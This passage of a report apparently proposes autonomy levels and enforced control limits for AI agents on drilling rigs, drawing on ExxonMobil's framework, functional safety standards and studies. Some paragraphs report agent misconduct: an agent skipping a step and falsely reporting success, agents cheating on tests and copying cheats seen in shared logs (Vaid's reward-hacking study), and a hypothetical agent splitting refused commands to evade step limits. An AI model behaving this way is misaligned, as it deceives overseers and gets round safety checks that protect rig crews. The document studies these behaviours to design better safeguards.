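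A3 is too broad to use on a rig without more detail. It covers actions that a person approves, actions that people can reverse, and unapproved actions with some other mitigation. An agent that waits for the driller's approval to close the well could be A3, and so could one that closes it and then sounds an alert, so the permission has to state which condition applies. A smaller problem, at the bottom of the scale, is that an A1 agent carries out a bounded task when a person calls it, while an A2 agent only recommends. A reviewer who moves an agent from A2 to A1 to reduce risk should check that the change doesn't give it access to equipment.

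### Two deployments at ExxonMobil

One of the deployments repairs gaps in the live drilling measurements that a data platform collects. When a user asks the system to find and fix gaps, a supervising agent calls one specialised agent to find the gap, another to read the job logs for its cause, and another to start a "backfill" job that replaces the missing data. Each of these agents usually reasons for only three or four steps, because language models are less reliable over longer chains.

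ExxonMobil rates each specialised agent at C3 but the whole system at C4, because together the agents break a goal into steps and carry them out. It limits the system to A3, so a person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can step in. An unsupervised backfill could corrupt data that other systems depend on, or waste a lot of computing. Zheng and colleagues justify A3 over a purely advisory role by arguing that people can check the repairs against independent data and reverse them. They also consider A2 workable.

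The other deployment, the adviser for oilfield engineers mentioned earlier, sends each question to one specialist agent, which might search the field reports, read an engineering drawing or calculate an equipment size. ExxonMobil rates the adviser at C3 because it doesn't plan a series of steps across several agents. The company holds it at A2 because sizing decisions are hard to reverse, nobody has an independent source of truth for checking its conclusions, and the right interpretation often depends on knowledge that engineers have never written down. At A2 a failure is a bad recommendation, which an engineer may or may not catch. ExxonMobil could later raise individual workflows to A3 if automatic checks become good enough.

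Both systems are one level below their cap, but Zheng and colleagues say this is not a rule. A company can go up to the cap when it understands and manages the risk well.

### Why a group of agents needs its own rating

Rating the data system as a whole raised its capability rating from C3 to C4, which also raised its cap. Rating it this way makes reviewers consider what the agents can do together before choosing a level, though it also seems to reward adding agents.

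*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives a multi-agent system the highest risk tier of any of its members. This rule accounts for a dangerous member, but it can miss a danger that exists only when the members are combined. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points to this problem, arguing that language-model agents become more unpredictable when several of them interact.

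Limits that are safe for each agent separately can be unsafe when agents act together. In the example well constructed earlier, the mud pressure during circulation was 4.4 bar below the fracture pressure. Suppose one agent controls the pump rate, another the choke and a third the speed of lowering pipe, and each may raise the pressure at the bottom by up to 3 bar. If the calculated pressures are right, none of them can fracture the rock alone, so a reviewer who assessed each agent separately would approve all three. But any two acting at once can raise the pressure by up to 6 bar, which exceeds the margin.

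### Gaps in ExxonMobil's reasoning

The procedure depends on whether the risk is acceptable, which ExxonMobil decides with an existing questionnaire that the paper does not reproduce. This is reasonable for ExxonMobil, which has used its wider review process for two years and has trained risk advisers. Other companies also have good reason to apply their own risk limits. But Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers and organisations to reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, and two companies could follow every step and still rate the same agent differently, one at A2 and the other at A4, solely because their questionnaires differ.

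The argument about reversibility is also weaker than it looks, because people can reverse an error only after they find it. Zheng and colleagues call the data repairs reversible, but they also list "silent data-quality regressions" as a danger, meaning that the data get worse without anyone noticing. Suppose a backfill enters tank volumes that are slightly too smooth, and an engineer uses them to set the kick alarm on the next well. Restoring the old data would take minutes, but it wouldn't correct the alarm or undo anything the crew did because of it.

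A better test is whether people can finish the correction before the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to undo < time until harm

The repairs probably pass if the system compares every backfill with the original sensor records before anyone uses the data, but many would fail if someone checked only a monthly sample. ExxonMobil has some of the necessary controls, including human approval of consequential repairs and an audit record that nobody can alter. The two deployments show how ExxonMobil chose the autonomy levels. Zheng and colleagues say the deployments also demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no error rates or incident counts that would help show whether the choices were right.

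### Criteria for a single decision

A company can assess risk more consistently by asking about the same five properties of every decision: how bad a mistake would be, whether people can reverse it, whether anyone can check the result, how much time there is, and how familiar the situation is. This list is close to two published ones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes criticality, uncertainty, verifiability and reversibility among the properties that matter when handing over a task. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), written for software security, uses consequence, reversibility, time, verifiability and exposure to attackers. The list here replaces exposure to attackers with familiarity because rock isn't an adversary, but a company should still lower an agent's autonomy level if outsiders could tamper with its sensor data.

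Severity has to include the harm from doing nothing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* defines it as the harm that follows if the action is wrong. That is enough for a decision like merging new code, where waiting usually does little harm. But on a rig, leaving a well open during a kick can be much worse than closing it unnecessarily.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important property, because an error that can be undone leads to expense rather than lasting damage. A driller can take weight off the bit in seconds, but reversing a change in mud density takes much longer because the crew has to mix new mud and circulate it through the well.

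An agent may not treat reversible and irreversible actions differently, so this needs to be tested. *DelegationBench* (2026) does so with pairs of scenarios that are identical except for one feature. In 12 of its 48 pairs, that feature is reversibility, such as whether a file is moved to the trash or permanently deleted. A drilling version could have the agent move surplus mud to a reserve tank in one scenario and discharge it in the other. The agent should be more likely to ask before discharging it.

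*DelegationBench* also distinguishes requests for permission from requests for missing information. An agent that detects a rise in tank volume may need to ask whether someone is transferring mud, while an agent that proposes heavier mud needs approval. If both requests appear on the driller's screen as "Proceed?", the driller might approve an action when the agent needed information.

Checks on an agent's results should not rely on the agent's own report. In *Designing Agentic AI Systems for Subsurface Workflows*, Ajibade describes an agent that interpreted well logs. To calculate how much of the rock's pore space contained water, the agent first needed to calculate the porosity, but it could skip that step, get a result that wasn't a number, and report success. The remedy was ordinary code that blocked each calculation until its inputs existed. Ajibade found full autonomy unreliable and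 allowed the agent to act alone only on steps that were repeatable, auditable and bounded by physics.

The time criterion compares how long the decision can wait with how long a competent person needs to review it. At a drilling speed of 20 metres per hour, the bit would advance a little over four metres in the 13 minutes that a new steering instruction took on the Troll field. That may be acceptable in a thick layer but too far in a thin one. If the decision can't wait for a review, requiring approval will make the action come too late, so the company has to either authorise the action beforehand, within limits, or leave it to people and existing safety equipment.

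Novelty matters because an error rate from testing applies only to situations like those in the test. An agent tested only with water-based mud has no proven error rate for detecting gas that dissolves in oil-based mud. The company can write the tested depths, mud types and sets of working sensors into the agent's permission, and automatically lower its autonomy level when conditions fall outside them. This won't catch every unfamiliar situation, because some important differences may be in rock that nobody has measured.

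An agent's own behaviour can also change which situations it meets. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) describes this effect for delegation in general, where people hand over authority before they know which problems will come up, and the agent may encounter different problems than they would have. For example, suppose an agent mishandles 1% of kicks and a crew mishandles 2%. If the agent drills closer to the pore pressure and has three kicks per well where the crew has one, it will mishandle more kicks per well, even though it is less likely to mishandle any given kick.

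### Combining the criteria

Liu and colleagues score twelve properties of an agent from 1 to 3 and place the agent in the high-risk tier if any property scores 3. Averaging the scores would hide the one that matters most. An agent with a 3 for reversibility and a 1 for everything else would average about 1.2, close to the minimum. The drawback for a rig is that almost every physical action scores 3 on something, so the tier would do little to separate a small change to the weight on the bit from the removal of a barrier.

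*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) is stricter, ruling out an agent whatever its advantages if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or if nobody can verify the outcome. That is a sensible default for office work, where a person can usually do the job a little later. In drilling, it would rule out an agent that closes the well during a kick, even if the driller had collapsed. But the paper also rules out an agent where a fixed workflow already does the job adequately. If closing the well at a set flow and volume works, the company can use a simple controller instead of a language model. Official advice against letting language models make safety decisions, covered later, supports that choice.

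A workable rule is to rate each decision on how severe its consequences could be, how easily it can be reversed, how easily it can be checked and how novel it is, then set the agent's autonomy level by the worst rating. Under this rule, time pressure raises the level only when acting reduces the danger, as closing a well during a kick usually does.

### Weighing mistakes against delay

When a person could review the decision but the review would take time, the company can compare expected costs. The agent acts if

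*p*ₐ · *L* < *p*ₕ · *L* + *D*

Here *p*ₐ and *p*ₕ are the chances that the agent and the human decide wrongly, *L* is the loss from a wrong decision, and *D* is the cost of waiting for the human. Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time and the human 1%, and the delay costs $100,000.

| Possible loss | Agent's expected error loss | Human's expected error loss plus delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
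| $5 million | $100,000 | $150,000 | The agent acts |
| $500 million | $10 million | $5.1 million | The agent waits |

The two options cost the same when *L* = *D* / (*p*ₐ − *p*ₕ), which is $10 million here. When *L* is lower, the agent acts alone even though it makes twice as many mistakes, because the delay would cost more than the extra mistakes.

Research on language-model agents has produced rules of the same form. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) considers an agent that can hand its work to a stronger model partway through. If we ignore the cost of letting the weaker agent finish, it should hand over when its chance of being right falls below *q* − *γ*/*L*, where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right, *γ* is the cost of handing over, and *L* is the loss from an error. With the figures above, the threshold is 97% for a $5 million loss and 98.98% for a $500 million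 loss. The agent is right 98% of the time, so it should act in the first case and hand over in the second.

The rule's weak point is the agent's estimate of its own accuracy. Shaikh shows mathematically that errors in this estimate increase the losses from following the rule, and the worst case is an agent that is confidently wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models for such errors. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it to a person. The study inferred the models' estimates of their own accuracy from these choices.

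The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. The researchers then trained another model to calculate the expected costs before deciding. It chose correctly almost every time when they gave it the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without that information, it made up accuracy figures and chose correctly in about 84% of cases. These are fairly small or older models, and newer ones may estimate their accuracy better. A company should still take *p*ₐ from its own tests, not from the agent's own estimate.

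Even a measured error rate needs a margin for uncertainty. If the 2% came from four errors in 200 test cases, the true rate could be as high as 4.5%, at the same 95% confidence as before. The agent's expected loss in the $5 million case would then be $225,000, more than the $150,000 for waiting, so the decision would go to the human. The human's 1% is also uncertain, and is often based on even fewer cases.

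The rule also has a serious flaw: if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the human, it may act however large the possible loss is. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would get authority over a $500 million decision, with a one-in-200 chance of losing the whole amount. The company should therefore apply its limits on severe outcomes first, and use the delay rule only for decisions that pass them.

Finally, the rule treats each decision as if it stood alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a simple cost model that includes the way unreviewed errors feed into later actions:

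cost per action = *c* · (1 − *a*) + *h* · *a* · (1 + *β* · *a*)

In this formula, *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* measures how strongly errors spread. In the paper's example, when the harm is about a third of the cost of a review, leaving 78% of actions unreviewed gives the lowest total cost. That share falls to 8% when the harm is 80% of the cost of a review, and to zero when the harm exceeds it. The paper presents the model as conceptual and the numbers as illustrative. On a rig, errors can spread because each change to the pumps or the choke alters the readings used to decide the next one. A company could limit how many changes an agent makes in a row before a person looks at the overall trend.

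### Closing a well and reopening it

The delay rule uses a single loss for every wrong decision, but closing a well and reopening it have very different ones. Suppose that closing it unnecessarily costs $200,000 in lost time and stuck pipe, and that waiting during a real kick adds $5 million in expected harm. If *k* is the chance that the kick is real, closing the well is better when

*k* · $5 million > (1 − *k*) · $200,000

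which is true whenever *k* is above about 4%. Even 25 unnecessary closures for every real kick would be worth it on these figures, although a crew that had sat through 25 false alarms might well switch the system off.

An agent needs to be more certain to reopen a well than to close it. If waiting for a supervisor costs $100,000 and reopening an unsafe well causes a $50 million loss, the agent would have to be more than 99.8% sure that the well was safe before reopening it alone. An agent whose judgement is right 99% of the time could sensibly close the well on its own but not reopen it.

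The industry already trains people this way. Guidance from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP), *Recommendations for enhancements to well control training, examination, and certification*, recommends that crews feel able to shut in a well "without consulting superiors" when in doubt, and that they investigate afterwards. An automatic shut-in needs the same exceptions as the guidance makes for crews, which include managed pressure drilling and cases where the equipment or the rock might not withstand the pressure of a closed well.

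Companies have also built such systems. JPT describes a project in which an operator, a rig contractor and an equipment supplier chose to begin by automating the first response to an influx. Their software assists the crew. In *Engineering, simulator testing help to integrate automated well control*, Atchison and Dunphy describe a more autonomous system that identifies the influx, takes control of the drilling equipment and closes the well. They work for the companies behind it, and they tested it on simulators and a full test rig. The tests are evidence that the sequence works, but they don't establish how often the system would miss a kick or raise a false alarm on working rigs.

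### An illustrative table for a drilling rig

The example levels below assume a well with good sensors and an agent that has passed its tests. "Act" means the agent acts within set limits and reports what it did. "Ask" means it acts only after a named person approves. Both fall under ExxonMobil's A3. "Advise" is A2, where a person carries out the action.

| Decision | Highest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
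| Trim the weight on the bit within the planned range | Act | The driller can see the effect within seconds and reverse it |
| Change the pump rate | Act with a wide margin; ask with a narrow one | The setting is reversible, but fractured rock may not recover |
| Change the steering target | Ask | Nobody can undrill a hole, and there is usually time for a review |
| Adjust the choke in managed pressure drilling | Act | Corrections have to be fast, and sensors show the result quickly |
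| Shut in the well at signs of a kick | Act | Waiting is usually more dangerous than a false alarm |
| Cut the pipe and disconnect a floating rig | Advise | The damage is severe and the choice depends on the whole situation |
| Change the mud density | Advise | The effect is slow, and an error in either direction can cause a kick or losses |
| Accept a barrier test | Advise | A wrong pass may go unnoticed until the barrier is needed |
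| Replace heavy mud with a lighter fluid | Advise | It removes a barrier |
| Resume after a shut-in | Advise | Waiting is cheap compared with reopening an unsafe well |

The choke limits need to define when the agent hands over control. *The Integration of Managed Pressure Drilling MPD and Automated Well Control Technology*, from the oilfield services company Weatherford, describes a pressure system that handles an influx within preset limits and a separate automatic system that shuts in the well if the influx is too large. The choke agent's authority would end at that point. It should not be able to postpone the shut-in, even if it predicts that its next correction will work.

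US offshore rules already divide emergency actions in a similar way. Under eCFR's *Well Operations and Equipment*, floating rigs that hold position with thrusters need two automatic systems that seal the well. One acts if the upper part of the blowout preventer disconnects, and the other if the preventer loses both its hydraulic supply and its control signals. These conditions are simple enough for fixed rules. The sequence that disconnects the rig in other emergencies is "manually activated". The toolpusher, the operator's representative or a crew member must also watch the rig floor continuously unless the well is secured, so an agent with authority to shut in would work alongside that person.

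The agent can do most of the calculation for mud density while an engineer makes the decision. If an offshore crew can no longer keep the safe drilling margin in its permit, eCFR's *What are the requirements for pressure integrity tests?* lets the operator either stop drilling and get the regulator's approval for a remedy, or notify the regulator and follow an industry procedure for lost circulation. An agent could stop drilling when the margin is lost, but it shouldn't choose between these options.

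The two outcomes of a barrier test should have different autonomy levels. In a negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether the cement and plugs hold back the fluid outside. Flow or a pressure build-up suggests a leak. The offshore rules require an immediate investigation after any such sign, and the regulator's approval before a retest if the failure is real. An agent could be allowed to declare a possible failure and halt the work, since a false alarm causes some delay. A false pass is more like ExxonMobil's silent data errors because everyone who works on the well afterwards will rely on it, so only a person should be able to accept the test.

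The crew replaces heavy mud with a lighter fluid on the basis of that result, so they may be about to remove one barrier because of a mistaken belief about another. If the change would leave the well underbalanced, US offshore operators need approval for a step-by-step procedure before they start. Under IOGP's guidance, any change to procedures that affects a key barrier needs a formal risk assessment and a sign-off. The agent can still help by comparing the volumes going into and coming out of the well, and it could have authority to stop the pumps if the volumes don't match.

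The permissions also need a shared pressure limit, because the pump rate, the choke and the mud density all use up the same margin. In the constructed example, if the choke agent has already added 3 bar, the pump agent should have only 1.4 bar left, less an allowance for measurement error. If that error were 5 bar, no margin would remain, and both agents would have to ask before raising the pressure.

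No table will list every decision, so anything missing from it should default to "advise" until someone assesses it. The agent should have no authority over the table. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reserves three decisions for people at every level of autonomy: changing an agent's limits, accepting remaining risk and disabling a safeguard. Otherwise, an agent that may act only within a pressure limit could give itself more authority by raising the limit.

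## Building the limits into the control system

An agent may exceed a pressure limit even if its instructions include that limit. A language model can misread the instruction, and an optimiser can follow it using a wrong estimate of the pressure. The limit is binding only when every command must pass through software or equipment that enforces it and that the agent cannot change.

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes limits built into the control program of a laboratory machine that coats mirrors with thin layers of material. A language-model agent writes the coating recipes, and the program, which already controlled the hardware, enforces what the agent may do. The agent is therefore "bounded by construction rather than by instruction". However, some rules, such as limits on how fast the power may rise, are only project policy, so the machine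 would not stop an agent that ignored them. Nobody has tested the safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it. A drilling company could mark in its own permission table which limits the equipment enforces and which are only written policy.

### What the check has to know

The simplest limit is to give an agent no tool for a command it doesn't need. An agent that advises on mud density has to read the tank volumes, but it doesn't need a tool that opens a valve. The rig's control system should also reject valve commands from that agent's account, in case the agent finds another way to send them, such as writing its own script. *Requirements for a Drilling and Wells Interoperability Standard*, from DWIS, an industry group standardising how outside software connects to rigs, requires applications to prove their identity and obtain authorisation before they join the system.

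A permitted command can still be dangerous at the wrong moment. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give the example "set machine speed to 100 RPM", which is safe when the light beam guarding a machine is clear and unsafe when something interrupts it. A filter that reads only the text receives the same words both times. If it allows the command with probability *q*, its expected number of correct answers over the two cases is

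*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

so it gets one of the two right on average, however capable the model is.

Taukoor and colleagues tested four fairly small open-weight models on 15 such pairs. Given only the text, one model allowed everything and was right in 17 of 50 cases. Another denied everything and was right in 33, but only because the test contained more unsafe cases than safe ones. Neither got both halves of any pair right. When the researchers added the rules and the state of the machine, the models solved between 0 and 13 pairs. A program that applied the rules directly solved all 15, but the same rules had defined the correct answers. Newer models would probably do better with the machine's state, but no model can reliably solve the pairs without it.

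On a rig, the software that checks a pump command needs the current depth, mud properties, pipe movement and well pressure. When a rule is as clear as a pressure limit, ordinary code can apply it more predictably than a language model.

### Bounds, approvals and expiry

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change settings on a real low-humidity air-handling plant. Every command goes through the same checks in the same order. The software confirms that the agent may change that setting, that the value is within the permitted range, and that nobody has recently changed the plant by hand. It then checks the size of the step, the hourly and cumulative change, and the time since the last change. If the command passes, the software writes the value and reads it back. It records every command, including those it refuses.

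Without the cumulative limit, an agent that may raise the pump rate by only 50 litres per minute at a time could do so 20 times. The check for human action stops the agent from speeding up the pumps a minute after the driller has slowed them. Joo and Kim's agents brought the plant to its target in 12 of 14 live runs, so the checks left them enough freedom to be useful, but reaching a target is not evidence of how the checks would handle a dangerous command.

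When a command needs approval, the approval should cover one specific value and lapse after a few minutes. If a driller approves a flow rate of 2,300 litres per minute at 10:00, that approval should no longer apply at 10:20, when the hole may contain more cuttings. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for evaluating industrial advice from language models, and a live system could use two of its rules. An agent's authority may narrow when its evidence gets worse, but a request from the model cannot widen it. And when the framework simulates a proposal's consequences, the agent cannot shorten the simulated period to leave out delayed harm.

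Authority should also lapse when data go stale. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, treat a language model as a slow supervisor that sets targets for a fast controller. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the last target. That works for a brief interruption, but the target may become unsafe if nothing updates it. The company can estimate how long to allow:

longest acceptable age = pressure reserved for drift / fastest likely drift

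If the company reserves 2 bar and accumulating cuttings can raise the pressure by 0.2 bar per minute, the setting should expire after 10 minutes. A sudden blockage would use up the 2 bar much faster, so the rig also needs an alarm that responds within seconds.

### One request to raise the pump rate

In the hypothetical well used earlier, the mud pressure at 3,000 metres is 466.5 bar during circulation. Here the rock is stronger and fractures at 485.6 bar, which leaves a margin of about 19 bar. The company reserves 10 bar for errors, so about 9 bar is available. The pumps run at 2,000 litres per minute, and the agent requests 2,500 to remove more cuttings.

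If friction grows with the square of the pump rate, the request would raise it from 25 to 39 bar. The well would probably withstand the extra 14 bar, but half of the reserve would be gone. The highest acceptable rate is the one that raises friction to 34 bar:

2,000 × √(34 / 25) ≈ 2,330 litres per minute

| Check | What the system finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may set the pump rate while drilling | Pass |
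| Age of the data | The latest downhole pressure is 20 seconds old; the limit is 60 | Pass |
| Recent human action | The driller last changed the pumps 40 minutes ago; the agent must wait 10 | Pass |
| Fixed range | The company allows 1,500 to 2,600 litres per minute | Pass |
| Change in the past hour | The increase is 500; the limit is 600 | Pass |
| Calculated maximum | The well can take 2,330 | Reduced to 2,330 |
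| Rate of change | The pumps may speed up by 100 litres per minute each minute | Takes just over three minutes |
| Read-back | The pumps report 2,330 | Logged and reported to the agent |

The system would refuse the same request if the pressure reading were three minutes old, or if the driller had slowed the pumps two minutes earlier.

NORCE's drilling system reduces excessive requests in this way, whether they come from software or from the driller. According to *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling*, it continuously recalculates the maximum from conditions such as depth, temperature, cuttings load and pipe movement. It also limits how fast the pumps speed up, because a rapid increase causes a pressure spike that can fracture the rock or be mistaken for a blockage. Cayeux originally proposed such limits to help people run the pumps, in *Safe Mud Pump Management while Conditioning Mud*,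 because pump-operating errors were a fairly common cause of fractured rock in wells with narrow margins.

When the control system reduces a value the agent requested, such as a pump rate, it has to report the reduced value to the agent. Otherwise the agent would plan as if the pumps were clearing more cuttings than they are. If partly carrying out a command would be worse than not carrying it out at all, the system should either carry it out in full or refuse it. For example, a valve that closes halfway may erode without stopping the flow.

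NORCE's system continues monitoring after the change. If the pump pressure rises too far above the predicted value, the system slows the pumps to a preset rate, lifts the bit so that it stops producing cuttings, and observes the response. It then either stops the pumps or calculates a new rate that the hole can take. Once the flow is stable, it moves the pipe up and down to wear away the blockage.

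### Functional safety standards

These checks share some weaknesses with the agent. Both the agent and the calculated maximum depend on the downhole gauge, and if it reads 10 bar too low, the whole reserve in the example disappears. The assurance company DNV's report for Havtil, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), concludes that nobody can rely on a barrier unless something completely independent of the faulty software can detect the unsafe condition.

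Rigs have little protection of this kind against fracturing the rock. The relief valve on a mud pump keeps the pump and pipework from bursting, but it would not respond to a few extra bar of pressure at the bottom of the well. An alarm that compares the flow into the well with the flow out uses different sensors, so it could catch the gauge error, but only after mud had started flowing into the rock.

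Process plants have more formal protection, built to two international standards. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems across industries, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process industries. A safety function under these standards does one defined job, such as closing a feed valve when the pressure in a vessel reaches 11 bar. The company has to identify the hazard, decide how much the function must reduce the risk, and specify the trigger, the response time and the safe state. It then has to show that the hardware is reliable enough, that engineers used suitable methods to develop and check the software, and that there are procedures for managing later changes and periodic tests.

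The required reliability is called a safety integrity level, or SIL. For functions that rarely have to act, each level sets a range for the probability that the function fails when needed. The last column applies the earlier formula for runs without a failure to the highest, and so least demanding, probability in each range.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Clean independent tests for 95% confidence |
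|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 30,000 |

If a vessel would exceed its pressure limit once every two years without the safety function, and the company accepts one such event in 1,000 years, the function can fail at most once in 500 demands, which is SIL 2. IEC 61511 lets a company credit an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. The cap on the pump rate would therefore receive no more credit than that, however well it worked, unless engineers built it as a safety function.

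A learned model could pass 300 tests and still not qualify, because the standards also require evidence of how engineers developed the software. In conventional code, an engineer can trace each requirement to the lines that implement it. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, and nobody can identify which of them make it close the valve at 11 bar. Retraining changes those numbers, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Markussen and colleagues add that some AI systems give different results for the same input, which makes them harder to validate. The 2010 software part of IEC 61508 marks AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

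Markussen and colleagues therefore don't expect AI in safety functions soon. They think it may enter control functions earlier, because the requirements there are looser as long as separate safety functions are in place. They also suggest that AI could eventually activate a safety function that only people activate today. On a rig, an agent could give the crew a second way to close the well during a kick, while the driller's button keeps working.

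Standards bodies are still working out how AI fits into functional safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The second of these is the arrangement recommended here for rigs. A follow-up series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says the series has the same scope, with added detail on machine learning and on how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 of the series, which contains worked examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can change a good deal, so a buyer should ask any supplier that claims to follow TS 22440 which version it used.

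### Why drilling has no universal safe state

The requirement to specify a safe state is usually manageable in a process plant. Many distillation columns, for example, can be made safe by shutting off the heat and the feed. In a well, however, each obvious way of stopping can create another hazard.

Stopping the pumps removes the 25 bar of friction pressure in the constructed well, so the pressure at the bottom falls to 441.5 bar. If the pore pressure were 447 bar, the well would be safe while the mud circulated but would start to kick once the pumps stopped.

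Shutting in the well holds back the kick, but pressure builds up at the top and adds to the pressure at every depth. Suppose it reaches 20 bar. At 3,000 metres the total is about 461 bar, well below the fracture pressure. At 1,000 metres, the mud already exerts 147 bar, and rock of the same relative strength fractures at 162 bar. The extra 20 bar raises the pressure there to 167 bar, so the rock cracks 2,000 metres above the kick. Shutting in is still usually the right response to a kick, but an agent with authority to do it needs to know the strength of the weakest exposed rock, not just the rock at the bit.

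Pipe that is held still can stick, so holding it still is not generally safer than moving it. JPT reports that freeing stuck pipe often takes days or even weeks.

The best immediate response also depends on the fault. If the load on the hoist is too high or too low, NORCE's system moves the pipe in the opposite direction, allowing for stretch in the string when it calculates how far to move the top. If the torque is too high, the system stops the rotation, lets the pipe unwind and lifts the bit. A single emergency stop that froze all the machines would prevent both responses.

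### Safe Mode Management

Safe Mode Management puts the rig into a temporary safe state suited to the current operation, then hands control to the driller. The conference programme *Drilling Automation* lists the method as joint work by NORCE, the equipment maker National Oilwell Varco and the software company Sekal. Havtil contrasts it with shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator.

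In NORCE's system, one module continuously tracks the state of the process and what the rig is doing. If equipment or communications fail, or if an automatic recovery doesn't work, a second module chooses the actions for that situation. For example, if the link to an agent fails during drilling, the rig might stop lowering the pipe, lift the bit slightly, and keep pumping and rotating, which maintains the pressure and helps keep the pipe from getting stuck. If the link fails while the crew is adding a length of pipe, those actions are impossible, and the rig might only need to keep the pumps from restarting until the driller takes over.

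The safe-mode actions have to run on the rig's own control system, because the outside software may have failed. DWIS therefore requires the interface to detect a lost connection so that the rig's side can respond. An agent can send updated safety settings, but the rig has to store them before the connection is lost.

DWIS leaves each rig's control system to handle different safety settings from several programs. For pump rate, the lowest maximum is a sensible default. But one program's minimum for clearing cuttings may be higher than another's maximum for protecting the rock. In that case, the control system should stop drilling ahead and alert the driller.

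DWIS expects the temporary state to last at least a few tens of seconds. That may be enough time for the crew to take the controls, but understanding the situation could take longer, and the design of the crew's work needs to account for this. The crew also can't depend on a slow agent for help during the handover. The mining prototype discussed next took 70 to 130 seconds to answer a question.

### Testing the idea on a mining prototype

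*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes EI2ROC, a language-model system for mine control rooms. One agent receives a dispatcher's question, passes parts of it to specialised agents, and combines their answers. The mining company Eramet tried the system at an operating site from April to June 2026.

The system has suggestion, approval and automatic modes, which roughly match "advise", "ask" and "act" in the earlier permission table. The company can set the mode for each agent and type of situation. Automatic mode covers only reversible actions that the company has authorised in advance.

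Only the mode settings route safety-critical and irreversible actions to a person. The design also includes an independent layer of health, safety and environmental rules, but the prototype does not yet enforce them. The prototype does check data format, identity, scope of access and request rate, and it keeps an append-only log.

These checks would miss some serious mistakes. For example, a later version might route haul trucks at a mine that has closed a road for blasting. If someone had put truck routing in automatic mode by mistake, a command to use that road could have the right format, come from an authorised agent and arrive at an acceptable rate, and nothing else would stop it. An independent rule layer would compare the route with the list of closed roads in every mode.

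The present risk is probably small. The four queries that Guerin and colleagues report in detail were performance reviews, a trend analysis and a diagnosis of one machine. Conventional systems still handle fast control of equipment. The researchers say which parts are unfinished, but they report no controlled evaluation of safety, so the trial provides no evidence that automatic mode would stay within its limits. Before enabling automatic mode, a company could deliberately set the modes wrongly in a simulator and send commands that the safety rules forbid. If any command gets through, the mode settings are the only protection against it.

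### Whether a second AI agent is an independent check

A company might use a second AI agent, rather than written rules, to check the first one's commands. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 relevant experiments. Agents worked on programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade, but it could also report the fault.

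In one experiment, an AI reviewer running on the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so sharing a model did not stop it from recognising this kind of violation. However, the rejected cheats stayed in a record that other agents could read, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw one (about 34%) then cheated too. In a separate experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

The more often agents try to cheat, the more cheats get past the reviewer. If the reviewer misses 1 in 172 cheats, agents that cheat on 7% of 1,000 tasks would get about 0.4 cheats approved, and agents that cheat on 34% would get about two. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed. Approving a cheat would also make matters worse, since 94% of agents in Vaid's teams that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat.

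Similarly, if agents on a rig shared a log of commands, one might get around a limit on step size by splitting a refused request into smaller steps, and others could copy the method. The cumulative limit described earlier would block this particular method. The company could also keep refused commands in the audit log but out of the records that agents read, although Vaid did not test whether this works. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating when the record did not label the cheat as accepted. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

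The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than a GPT model, so the ranking may depend on the task. All the tasks were programming problems, so a reviewer that recognises forbidden code may still miss a dangerous pump rate.

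For a physical hazard, the main concern is that both agents make the same mistake. Reliability engineers estimate this with a common-cause factor *β*, the share of one agent's misses that the other is bound to repeat:

chance that both miss ≈ *β* · *p* + ((1 − *β*) · *p*)²

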